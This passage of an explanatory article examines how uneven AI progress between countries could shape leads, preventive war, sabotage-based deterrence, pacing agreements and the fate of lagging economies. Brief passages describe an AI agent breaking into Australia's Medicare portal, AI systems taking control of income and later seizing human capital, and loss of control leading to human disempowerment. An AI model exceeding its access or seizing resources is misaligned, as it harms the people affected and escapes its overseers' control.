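Trade, taxes and foreign shares help a follower only while the leader keeps its agreements. Passing the threshold early may also give the leader better weapons and spying, and robots to expand both. In a conflict, what matters is the follower's strength relative to the leader's, so a follower could lose its independence through a lag that barely reduced its income.

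### How long a lead would be decisive?

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* examines when a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would give it the power to dominate the world. He compares the length of the takeoff with the lag between the leading project and the next one. The leader will probably finish before anyone else starts if the takeoff lasts days or weeks, but several projects will go through it together if it lasts decades.

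To judge the likely lag, Bostrom looked at earlier strategic technologies. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched its first satellite about four months after the Soviet Union. Lags like these would leave a rival plenty of time in a ten-year takeoff and almost none in a one-month takeoff. But these examples come from races between two superpowers that were both spending heavily. China, by contrast, tested its first atomic bomb 19 years after the United States.

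Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that even gradual progress could produce such a lead. He assumed a future like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he judged that a great power 30 years ahead could have conquered the world. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of between three years and about four months would give the same advantage, and leads of that length are common among technology projects. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage this way at 30% or more.

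The leader could stay ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. Suppose it makes 12 discoveries a year and keeps them secret, while nine rivals make 10 each and publish them all. After a year the leader can use 102 discoveries and each rival can use 90.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later wrote that this argument "was wrong" because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 30 secret ideas and its rivals find 10 a year, the rivals need three years to catch up. Once everyone works ten times as fast, the rivals need less than four months, and the leader must hold 300 secret ideas to stay three years ahead. A leader can keep its lead in time if it produces most of its progress itself, but the lead shrinks if most of that progress comes from published work.

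Kokotajlo still thought that 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for one company. A country can have a larger share. AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose forecast of gradual progress Kokotajlo had borrowed, agreed that a major power might pull ahead and eventually win a war "handily", but doubted that a company could.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, argues that the outcome would depend on the gap in capabilities between countries, not on any country reaching a particular level of AI. If the United States had superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost all mental work) a week before China, it would not automatically gain supremacy. China would probably keep its power if its AI always stayed nearly as good.

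*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) concludes that no balance between superpowers would last unless they agreed to prevent dangerous AI. It argues that once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI also improves it fastest, so its lead grows until it can overwhelm everyone else. That country then either dominates the world or loses control of its AI, in which case humanity dies out or permanently loses power. Without an agreement, countries that are behind and see this coming can prevent it only by attacking the leader's AI programme, which would mean a war between superpowers. A second country could later gain the same advantage only if the first chose not to stop it.

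This argument depends heavily on the claim that the gap must grow. The gap might not grow if followers copied or rediscovered the leader's methods, or if a chip shortage slowed the leader more than its rivals. For the case where AI stops improving before it can automate AI research, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* lists dangers but makes no detailed forecast.

### Why a follower might attack first

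A preventive war is one that a country starts because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose a follower values its independence at 100 and life under the leader's control at 0. An attack on the leader's AI programme today has a 50% chance of preserving the follower's independence, and the war does it 30 worth of harm whether or not the attack succeeds. Attacking is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20. Two years later, when the leader has better weapons, the chance is only 10%, and attacking is worth 0.1 × 100 − 30 = −20, so the follower would rather give in, which is worth 0. If it expects this change, it does better to attack today.

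The leader would lose from a war too, and could offer to leave the follower with 40 out of 100. The follower would accept if it believed the offer. But in two years the leader could take everything while losing little, and the follower could not make it keep its word.

Small changes in what the follower believes can reverse the decision. In each row below, only one thing differs from the starting case.

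| What the follower believes | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 0 |
| There is a 30% chance that the leader never gains control over it | 20 | 30 |
| The leader will keep its promise of 40 | 20 | 40 |
| An attack has only a 25% chance of success | −5 | 0 |
| The war would cost 80, because it might turn nuclear | −30 | 0 |

The starting case also overstates the benefit of attacking, because it assumes that a successful attack protects the attacker for ever. Bombing a data centre might only delay the leader by a year.

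A RAND report quoted in the newsletter Import AI found that preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever is first. People who hold these beliefs face a dilemma, because convincing governments of them could make war more likely.

Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge the probability of such a war to be low in an earlier RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They think a country is more likely to start one to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop another country from gaining one. In the terms of the example, a leader that already has better weapons has a higher chance of winning and a lower cost of fighting. A follower that has almost caught up may therefore have more to fear from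 the leader than the leader has from it.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also gives reasons to doubt that there would be a war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless. Still, the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly in an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win. A race would also raise tensions over Taiwan and its chip factories.

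### Deterrence by sabotage

The threat of attack might keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and escalate to bombing data centres. Rivals have a reason to do this whether they expect the leading state to control its AI or lose control of it, because either could threaten their survival.

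Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' position, since sabotage is relatively easy. To keep it stable, they want governments to state in advance how they would escalate, place data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what happens inside them.

This works only if a follower notices a dangerous project in time. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), AI policy researcher Miles Brundage doubts that outsiders can tell from visible signals whether computing power serves civilian or military purposes. A data centre running a model for customers may look much like one training the next model.

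Secrecy can either prevent or provoke an attack on the leader. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, followers attack when the leader's progress is predictable or easy to see. A leader that hides its work well may avoid that attack, but its rivals also can't deter it. If they know it is hiding its work, they may assume the worst and attack on thin evidence. Opening data centres to inspection would calm a rival that found nothing alarming, but a rival that did find something would learn when to strike.

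The leader also has to believe the threat. If the gap widens a little every month, no single month's progress seems worth a war, and the follower may keep delaying until it is too weak to act. A vague red line makes this worse, because the leader can't tell which step would cross it. Cyberattacks are easier to threaten than bombing because they carry less risk of nuclear war, but Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether they would stop a programme.

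*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM compelling but objects to great powers threatening to attack each other to enforce limits on AI. It recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead. Under these measures, the follower would still have to judge whether the leader's promises were sincere, but a mistake would be less likely to start a war.

### The American nuclear monopoly

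Nuclear weapons offer a partial test of these arguments, because states acquired them years apart. The United States had them in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949 and China in 1964. The United States attacked neither country, although some people wanted it to strike while it had the advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

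The monopoly was probably never a decisive strategic advantage. For most of those four years the United States had few bombs, and it would have had to deliver them in bombers that the Soviet Union could try to shoot down. The Soviet army was in the middle of Europe, and American voters wanted their soldiers home. The United States could have destroyed cities with its bombs, but it could not have used them to govern a continent. In 1946 the American government offered to place nuclear technology under an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused the terms.

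AI could remove some of these obstacles. Robots might occupy and police a country without soldiers whose families want them home. AI can also help build better AI, whereas an atomic bomb did not speed up the design of the next one. Kokotajlo points out that the Soviet Union took four years to follow with its own bomb, even with spies inside the Manhattan Project. In a much faster race, a four-year lag could leave the follower far weaker. But some of the restraint came from the people in charge, and a different technology would not necessarily remove it.

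Once the followers had their own bombs, the leader's larger arsenal gave it little power over them. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the Perry World House collection, explains this by comparing conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7% the size of America's, but the United States can't safely invade it and hasn't been able to pressure it into giving up its weapons.

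A nuclear-armed follower would keep this protection after another country passed the threshold. Fearon sees only two ways the leader could remove it, by destroying every nuclear weapon in a single strike or by building an almost perfect defence. For the strike, the leader would have to find hidden submarines and mobile launchers all at once, in an operation nobody could rehearse at full scale. A missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled in with a shipment of drugs. Even with a brilliant design for a new weapon, the leader would have to build the weapon and train its forces to use it, which would give the follower time to add decoys or hide its own weapons better.

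Hendrycks and colleagues are less confident. They suggest that AI might locate mobile launchers, intercept missiles, or make the oceans "transparent" and so expose submarines. Rendall and colleagues cite the view that people who speculate about a superintelligence's methods may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon replies that we can't usefully discuss policy if we allow that AI may have any ability we can imagine, but he admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders.

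Fearon's practical objections are strongest early on, before the leader's factories and armed forces have changed much. They weaken if the leader has had time to build millions of robots and sensors. Even if the leader is never sure enough of success to strike, a follower that fears a strike could put its missiles on hair-trigger alert, which would make an accident more likely.

Most followers have no nuclear weapons, and the record is less comforting for them. According to *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026), some thirty states explored getting nuclear weapons between the 1950s and the 1980s, and most stopped short or turned back. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea acquired the weapons, Israel is presumed to have them, and outsiders have so far stopped Iraq and Iran from getting them. Before the recent American and Israeli war with Iran, officials described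 the country as on the threshold of a bomb. Levite and Dalton warn that some governments may conclude from the war that they need nuclear weapons of their own.

These cases fit Burdette and Demelash's view that countries with a powerful technology are more likely to use force to keep others from getting it. The cases also suggest that the follower's strength matters. The Soviet Union and China were dangerous to attack even before they had the bomb, and Iran was less so.

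### Can the leader make a believable promise?

The United States could try to make waiting more attractive to its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States might convince them that it would not threaten their survival, even if powerful AI made that easy.

A public promise puts the country's reputation at stake, but the country could gain far more by breaking the promise than it would lose in reputation. An aggressive government could behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. Paying a large sum as a guarantee may not help either, because a sum that is huge today could be trivial after a few years of explosive growth. A sincere government could also change its mind later, or lose an election to people who never agreed with the promise.

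Patell and Guest discuss ways to make trampling on rivals harder, and more damaging to the country that does it. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules their AI follows, and hardware might keep it from acquiring certain abilities. Rivals would still need some way to check these safeguards. Patell and Guest think the United States would struggle to reassure anybody if everyone were certain it was about to gain a decisive advantage. Rivals would be easier to reassure if they doubted that such an advantage was possible, or expected to catch up before long. In the example of preventive war, the follower prefers waiting to attacking if waiting gives it slightly more than a 20% chance of keeping its independence.

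### Agreements on pace

Countries could also agree to slow down, so that no one gets far enough ahead to frighten the rest. RAND has modelled the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest under certain conditions.

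An example with invented numbers shows how both can be right. Suppose two equal rivals would each get 50 from a pause. If they race, the winner gets 100 and the loser 0, but humans might lose control of the AI, an outcome both rivals value at −100. For simplicity, the chance of this is the same whether one side races or both do.

| Chance of losing control | Both pause | Race while the other pauses | Both race | Pause while the other races |
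|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 80 | 35 | −10 |
| 40% | 50 | 20 | −10 | −40 |

Each side is tempted to break the pause at 10%, where racing alone is worth 80, but not at 40%. The temptation ends at 25%, where racing alone is worth exactly 50. But even at 40%, a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. Each side therefore has to believe that the other has stopped, as well as agree about the danger.

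An unequal start makes the terms harder to settle. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning and the chance of losing control is 10%. Racing is then worth 62 to the leader and 8 to the follower, so the leader would refuse a pause that gave each of them 50. Both would gain from a deal that gave the leader between 62 and 92 and the follower the rest. Such a deal would preserve much of the leader's advantage, so a proud follower might struggle to accept it.

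Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose, because if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, racing towards it gives rivals a strong reason to attack. They think countries could cooperate instead. Cooperation would depend on checking that nobody was cheating, and Brundage suggests that inspectors could account for so much of a country's computing use that the rest would be too small to matter. *AI 2040*, a plan that Kokotajlo and others discussed with Lawfare, relies on the United States and China being very open with each other about their AI research.

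Some researchers in the leading country want it to prepare for an agreement. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The effort relies on other countries with advanced AI taking part, because if only one country paced its development, only that country would slow down.

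In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed American legislation that would require outside tests, let the government block risky training, and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Such a law would not bind developers in China. If American companies were six months ahead and only they waited, two waits of 90 days or three of 60 would use up almost the whole lead. A follower that depended on copying American models might also slow down, which would reduce the leader's loss.

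A smaller lead could calm a follower that feared domination, but it could also tempt one that hoped to win. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard far behind the leader waits to use a dangerous technology until it has learned to make it safer, unless it catches up, but that a very hostile laggard close behind is willing to cut corners for a chance to get ahead. If the leader slows down while relations stay bad, the most dangerous period may come just before the follower catches up.

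## How would a slow country live beside a fast one?

If the leader attacks nobody and the followers can't catch up quickly, countries growing at very different speeds have to live next to each other. In the milder version, Sytsma's stable gap, the leader stays ahead for decades without widening its lead. In the harsher version, the gap keeps widening while the slower country runs its elections, hospitals and schools much as before.

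### The permanent periphery

Leicht calls the harsher version the "permanent periphery." He writes mainly about middle powers, which have substantial economies but no frontier AI developer, and expects them to drift into the periphery through decisions that each look sensible.

Protectionism starts with the fear of losing access to foreign AI, which the American restrictions of 2026 made more concrete. The government tells its ministries to buy domestic AI, as large parts of Europe and East Asia already do. Domestic developers still have too little talent and money to match the Americans, so the government puts up barriers against American products. The country's other firms then pay more than their foreign rivals for worse AI. They lose sales, as manufacturers did in countries where energy became expensive, and the government has to protect them too. Those firms supply other firms, so the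 protection spreads to more industries. By the time the subsidies run out, opening the market again would expose much of the economy to far stronger competitors.

Leicht doesn't estimate how quickly this would happen. The speed depends on how much of a firm's costs go to AI. Suppose domestic AI costs twice as much as foreign AI for the same work. If AI makes up 5% of a foreign rival's costs, the protected firm's costs are 5% higher, and a low tariff could make up the difference. If AI makes up 60%, the protected firm's are 60% higher. The loop would therefore be weak at first and get stronger as the rest of the world automates. A government might avoid it by letting exporters use foreign AI and protecting domestic AI only in schools and ministries. South Korea did something similar in the 1960s, when it taxed many imports but let exporters bring in materials duty-free.

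South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries for a while and then successfully returned to world markets. Leicht doubts that today's middle powers could do the same. South Korea and Taiwan grew faster than the rest of the world because they had favourable demographics and a lot of catching up to do. Many middle powers have ageing populations and, in his view, more anxiety than ambition. The table uses invented growth rates to show the difference this makes.

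| Protected country | Productivity growth at home / abroad | At the start (abroad = 100) | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing latecomer | 7% / 3% | 25 | 37 | 54 |
| Slow middle power | 2% / 10% | 90 | 42 | 20 |

The latecomer's firms would find it easier to face foreign competition every year, and the middle power's firms would find it harder.

People in a slow country need not become poorer. If a country with 3% of world output grows at 2% a year while the rest of the world grows at 18%, Latham-Proença's rate for full automation, its output rises by 49% in 20 years but its share of the world's output falls to 0.17%. Its people could still sell holidays and Milanese suits, and use AI that was years behind the frontier but better than anything available in 2026. But the country would have little say in world affairs and little military strength to resist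 a demand from the leader. A domestic AI industry wouldn't help it bargain either, because the leader has no use for a worse version of its own product. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) recommends that middle powers instead compete at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

### Reasons to go slowly

Leicht accepts that a slow country may look wise at first, because job losses and unrest would probably hit the United States and China harder and the benefits would take time to spread. He compares the slow country to an eighteenth-century society that keeps its sailing ships and feels relieved when it hears of weavers smashing looms in England. That society changes its mind when it encounters steamships or learns that other countries have mass-produced penicillin.

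Going slowly could still have lasting benefits. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest that a faster transition may do more harm, and point to the "China shock", when a surge of Chinese imports destroyed American factory jobs faster than many workers could find new ones. Many workers can retire if their occupation disappears over 20 years, but most need another job at the same time if it disappears in two. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that gradual adoption can be best for society when a technology's harms are uncertain and its adopters don't bear all of them.

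A slow country can also learn from the leader's mistakes, if they show up before it copies them. If AI that runs power grids has a flaw that takes three years to appear, a country one year behind will already have installed the same AI. But with Latham-Proença's central figures, a three-year lag eventually leaves a country's income 38% lower than with no lag. A country could reduce this loss by waiting only where mistakes are hard to undo, as with power grids, and adopting AI quickly for office work.

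Countries may also move at different speeds without anyone choosing to. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that laws, customs and organisations affect how quickly a society takes up a technology, and that AI is already spreading at several speeds. The United States relies mostly on voluntary rules, while the European Union and China have binding ones. Jedlička thinks the EU's worker protection and social security may help it absorb job losses with less conflict, and that the Chinese government's control over the economy lets it steer how people use AI.

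Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in how a society behaves, caused by people's expectation of the technological singularity. It works like a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. He imagines hostility between people who live off the AI industry and people who have lost work or independence to it. If he is right, a slow country could go through political upheaval years before AI changes its economy, because its voters can see what is happening abroad. The paper offers historical analogies, such as the Luddites, but doesn't estimate how likely this is. It still gives a reason to doubt that slow countries would stay calm.

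### Elections, courts and treaties at two speeds

An economy growing 18% a year nearly doubles in a four-year term of office. The table shows how large the leader's economy would be, as a multiple of its original size, after some ordinary political intervals.

| Interval | Doubling every 15 years, as today | Doubling every 4 years | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years to write a regulation | 1.1 | 1.4 | 4 |
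| Four-year term of office | 1.2 | 2 | 16 |
| Ten-year treaty | 1.6 | 5.7 | 1,024 |

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course. Technology could speed up this much without people thinking any faster. It would be as if the century had taken its usual time but everyone had been awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

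Some delays are written into law. The American drug regulator, the FDA, must announce meetings of its advisory committees at least 15 days ahead, and it held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced the trial results. A rule can also be out of date soon after it takes effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of rules that apply to a model based on how much computing power was used to train it, which don't count the extra computing power that reasoning models such as o1 use on each answer. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that slow rulemaking can produce rules for a world that no longer exists. Regulating would be even harder for a slow country because most of the people who understood the technology would work abroad.

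Courts could fall behind because AI makes it easier to start cases without making it equally easy to decide them. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who sue in American federal courts without a lawyer, warns that AI may increase the number of complaints faster than courts can screen them. Courts must follow procurement rules and ethical standards, so judges can't simply adopt the same tools. Suppose a court decides 1,000 cases a year and gets 5% faster annually, while the number of new cases starts at the same level and doubles every year. After three years, the court has a backlog of about 10,700 cases, which would take more than nine years to clear at its current pace. Foreign companies with AI lawyers could create such a backlog in a slow country's courts without intending any harm.

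Treaties pose a different problem, because two countries that are equal when they sign may be very unequal a few years later. Suppose they agree to equal votes in an international body for ten years. If one economy doubles in size every four years and the other hardly grows, the first is almost six times as large by the end. The treaty formally protects the slow country but gives the fast one a growing reason to leave. Tying votes to the size of each economy instead would automatically reduce the slow country's influence. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, most respondents expected AI to outpace governments' capacity to regulate it within a decade. Most also thought strong global treaties or governing bodies were highly desirable, but much less likely to happen.

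The fast country's own institutions would be slow too, since its citizens vote only every few years and its judges need time to read. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help, but they think human brains and fixed schedules will still limit how fast institutions can make good decisions. A slow country might therefore be negotiating with officials who barely understand their own economy. If the fast country let AI negotiate, it could draft a new treaty overnight. The slow country could rent AI to read the draft just as quickly, but its parliament and voters would still need time to decide whether they wanted the treaty.

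### Hanson's cities of emulated minds

Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* gives the most detailed picture of fast and slow societies side by side. An "em" is an emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain that thinks and behaves as that person would. Its owner can copy it like any other file.

In a 2015 paper for Angle Journal, Hanson applies the argument about factory-made workers to ems. With labour growing as fast as capital, the economy might double every month or faster. Once renting an em cost much less than a human needs to live on, nearly all humans would have to stop working and live off their investments in the em economy.

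The ems would gather in a few huge cities. According to the same paper, doubling a city's population today raises output per person by about 10% but raises the cost of traffic congestion per person by 34%. Congestion would limit em cities much less because ems could meet in virtual reality. Ems would also want to be close together to avoid delays in communication. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says that ems typically run at 1,000 times human speed. At that speed, the 0.07 seconds or so that a message takes to cross the Atlantic and return would feel like more than a minute.

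In the blog post *The Future Of Cities*, Hanson infers that most ems might live in half a dozen cities or fewer, and that only about half a dozen nations would then have much political power. In South Korea, 53% of city dwellers already live in one city, and in Japan 44% do. Hanson takes this as weak evidence that cities would grow even larger if neighbouring countries were willing to let their own city life move there. At the extreme, nearly all ems would live in one city, whose government would in effect run most of the world economy.

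Humans would have the Earth outside the em cities, "at least for a while", but would find it hard to keep up with events inside them. During the FDA's 15 days of notice, a typical em would live through 41 years. Hanson expects the whole em era to last only a year or two before something else replaces it, so a human government elected at the start might still be in office at the end.

Humans as a group would become rich quickly, but only because they owned part of the em economy. People without investments would have no wages or profits, and neither would a country full of them. Hanson therefore advises everyone to acquire assets or insurance in advance. He also suggests being ready to loosen regulations so that ems can develop nearby, and raising children who are willing to emigrate to the new civilisation.

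This picture assumes that brain emulation is the first kind of cheap human-level AI, that ems compete freely, and that they respect human property. The first assumption looks doubtful now, because developers have made rapid progress by training AI on data. That also weakens the third, since ems would have human habits and perhaps a human regard for the law, while other AI might not. A post on Econlib (2016) objected that monthly doubling is an extraordinary claim and that Hanson doesn't have the evidence to support it. The argument about cities doesn't depend on growth that fast, but it does depend on short delays mattering to workers. AI companies now put many of their data centres wherever they can find land and power, so fast AI might spread over more countries than ems would.

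### A human economy beside a machine economy

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) considers AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. In most of the paper's scenarios, the income from this AI goes to human owners. In the "dual" economy, AI systems control the income themselves, either because companies gave them the authority in order to compete or because they took it. They then buy machines of their own. As long as they respect human property, the human and AI economies grow side by side.

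The human economy can keep growing while its share of the total shrinks towards zero. Suppose humans start with 90% of all capital and add 3% a year, while AI systems start with 10% and add 20% a year. After 40 years, humans have more than three times as much capital as they started with, but only 2% of the total.

Growiec and colleagues note that whether profits go to autonomous AI or to foreigners makes no difference to inequality within a country. In their framework, a country behind the frontier that uses foreign-owned AI is therefore in the same position as an economy partly under AI control. In both, inequality among residents may eventually fall because residents don't own the largest fortunes. The comparison covers only how income is divided among residents. A government can sue a foreign company or sign a treaty with its home country, but it might have no such options with an autonomous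 AI.

Growiec and colleagues also warn that the two economies may come into conflict over land, energy and minerals, which could make people on the periphery poorer in absolute terms even without violence. Suppose a household in the slow country spends 10% of its income on energy, and its income rises by 49% over 20 years. If rich buyers abroad push the price of energy up fivefold, the household can buy as much energy as before and have about 10% more left for everything else. If the price rises tenfold, buying the same amount of energy leaves it with 46% less for everything else than it had at the start. A slow country that exported energy could gain from the same price rise. In the last scenario Growiec and colleagues describe, the AI stops respecting human property and takes all the capital.

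### What crosses the border anyway

A country can refuse foreign AI and still suffer from its mistakes. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Officials caused some of the delay, judging by the emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government now plans a dedicated regulator and large penalties. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the new laws will start in 2027 and may force companies to report such breaches.

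Australia did have some influence over OpenAI, which has customers there and wants to keep them. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in October and described new safeguards. If Australia had barred the company, an agent could still have reached the portal over the internet, but Kwon would have had less reason to appear.

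Deliberate attacks are harder to handle, because criminals can look for the weakest target. Leicht points out that AI can empower criminals everywhere, so a country that doesn't use it still faces the danger. A country that keeps out the strongest AI also gives up a way to find flaws in its own software before attackers do. It would still benefit when foreign companies fixed the programs everybody uses, but probably nobody abroad would check the software that runs its tax office.

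Tariffs can keep cheap goods out of the home market, but they don't help a country's exporters abroad. Germany could tax cars from automated American factories when they arrived in Hamburg, but German carmakers would still have to compete with them on price in Brazil.

New medicines could be one of the largest benefits for a slow country, since patients can take them without any other change to the economy. But a regulator has to approve them first. If it can review 50 new drugs a year and laboratories abroad produce 500, the queue grows by 450 a year. The regulator could accept foreign approvals, which would bring the drugs to patients sooner but leave the decision about their safety to another country.

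People may also want to move. East Germany lost roughly one in six of its people to the richer West before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and many of those who left were young and skilled. A fast country might attract even more people but need little of their labor, since machines would do its work. If the fast country closed its borders, the slow one would keep its workers but lose the money that migrants send home, which in Tajikistan equals almost half of GDP.

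Trouble in the slow country can also hurt the fast one. Leicht recalls in *The Awareness Gap* that Rome's leaders were not very worried when the Goths crossed the Danube in 376 and devastated the eastern provinces. They understood how much they depended on those provinces only when the recruits and goods stopped coming, too late to prevent the sack of Rome in 410. A country that led in AI but still relied on Dutch chip-making machines or foreign minerals would have a similar reason to care about unrest in the countries that supplied them. That reason would weaken as it learned to make or replace these imports.

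## What could lagging countries do to keep a say?

A country needs more than legal independence to govern itself. Its government needs money to pay for what it decides, armed forces that can deter an attacker, and working systems to carry out its orders. A country that relied on foreign AI could lose some of each while keeping its parliament, its borders and its seat at the United Nations.

### Revenue, defence and working systems

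Governments collect much of their revenue from wages, and AI could move that money where they can't tax it. Suppose a Spanish bank replaces 50 clerks, each paid €50,000 a year, with foreign AI agents that cost €500,000 a year in total. The state takes 40% of those wages in income tax and social contributions, so it loses €1 million a year if the clerks find no other work. The bank's profit rises by €2 million, so a 25% corporate tax recovers €500,000. If the supplier charges €2 million for the same agents, the tax recovers only €125,000. Reed (2026), who interviewed Leicht, reports that he would pay for the transition with corporate income tax rather than taxes on AI use. That works only if the profits stay in the country.

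An army might use foreign AI to read satellite pictures, plan its supplies and find flaws in its own networks. The supplier's government could then weaken the army by delaying an update or forbidding certain uses. In the same interview, for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht imagines a dominant country that wants a follower's land or minerals, or a site there for a military base. The follower would have the legal right to refuse but no means of enforcing its refusal.

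Offices that run on foreign AI could also stop working if they lost access to it. Customers who lost Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026 could switch to other models or do the work themselves. A tax authority that had used one supplier's AI for ten years would find that harder, because the people who knew how to assess a return by hand would have left.

Reed objected that the United States already outmatches most countries, yet they get by, flying American fighter aircraft and storing their files with American companies while still disagreeing with Washington. Leicht agreed that the near term need not be catastrophic. But he expects independence to erode as the gap grows, because the United States could hurt a lagging country by cutting it off far more than that country could hurt the United States in return. Lagging countries can respond by depending less on the leader or by making the leader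 depend more on them.

### Choosing before the outcome is known

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) argues that the right response depends on how fast frontier AI improves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. If the premium is small, a country can use a cheap model and concentrate on using it well. If the premium is large and progress is fast, the United States has the means and a motive to restrict access, and a country needs something to bargain with. Governments have to commit money before they know which future they face.

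| Strategy | Main cost | Source of leverage | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy access and specialise | data centres, power, modern factories | AI companies want the country's electricity and industry | Washington overrules the companies |
| Build a shared frontier model | about $500 billion over four years | the members own the AI | members quit, or the US withholds chips |
| Trade chips for access | American retaliation | machines and parts that are hard to replace | the leader learns to make them |
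| Use open-weight models | chips and electricity to run them | nobody can recall a downloaded model | the best models stay closed |
| Adapt better than others | reform of ministries, firms and labour law | more value from the same AI | access ends or becomes expensive |

### Data centres for access

Leicht's preferred bargain is compute for access. A country lets an American AI company build data centres quickly, and the company guarantees the country access to the same models that American customers can buy. The company gets computing power it is short of and spreads its political risk over several countries. Leicht thinks a country could make such a deal if it could get a gigawatt of capacity running within one to two years.

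Speed matters more than cheap electricity or low taxes in attracting data centres. A financial model from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. A country with slow permits and a long queue for grid connections therefore has little to offer, however much land it has.

Leicht would rather countries sign deals with companies than with the American government. Britain had a technology agreement with Washington, and in December 2025 the American side brought food safety standards into the talks. A company with billions invested in British data centres would have its own reasons to lobby for Britain. Reed doubted that lobbying would matter much in an emergency. Leicht replied that the deal is meant for a different case, in which Americans are allowed to buy a model but foreigners are not.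 The Fable 5 cut-off would not have broken such a guarantee, since Americans lost the model too. The guarantee is therefore narrow, and access to restricted cyber or military models would require separate security agreements.

A country can also specialise in what AI needs to be useful. Leicht's example is a robot factory full of sensors, where an AI suggests a change, skilled workers make it, and the results go back to the AI. He thinks such factories may be almost as hard to build as the AI itself. He wants governments to screen foreign buyers now, because an owner might accept a few billion dollars for a plant that could give the country a place in the new economy for decades. But Chatham House notes that nobody knows which companies will hold key positions in the 2030s, so a government could easily protect the wrong ones.

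### A shared frontier model

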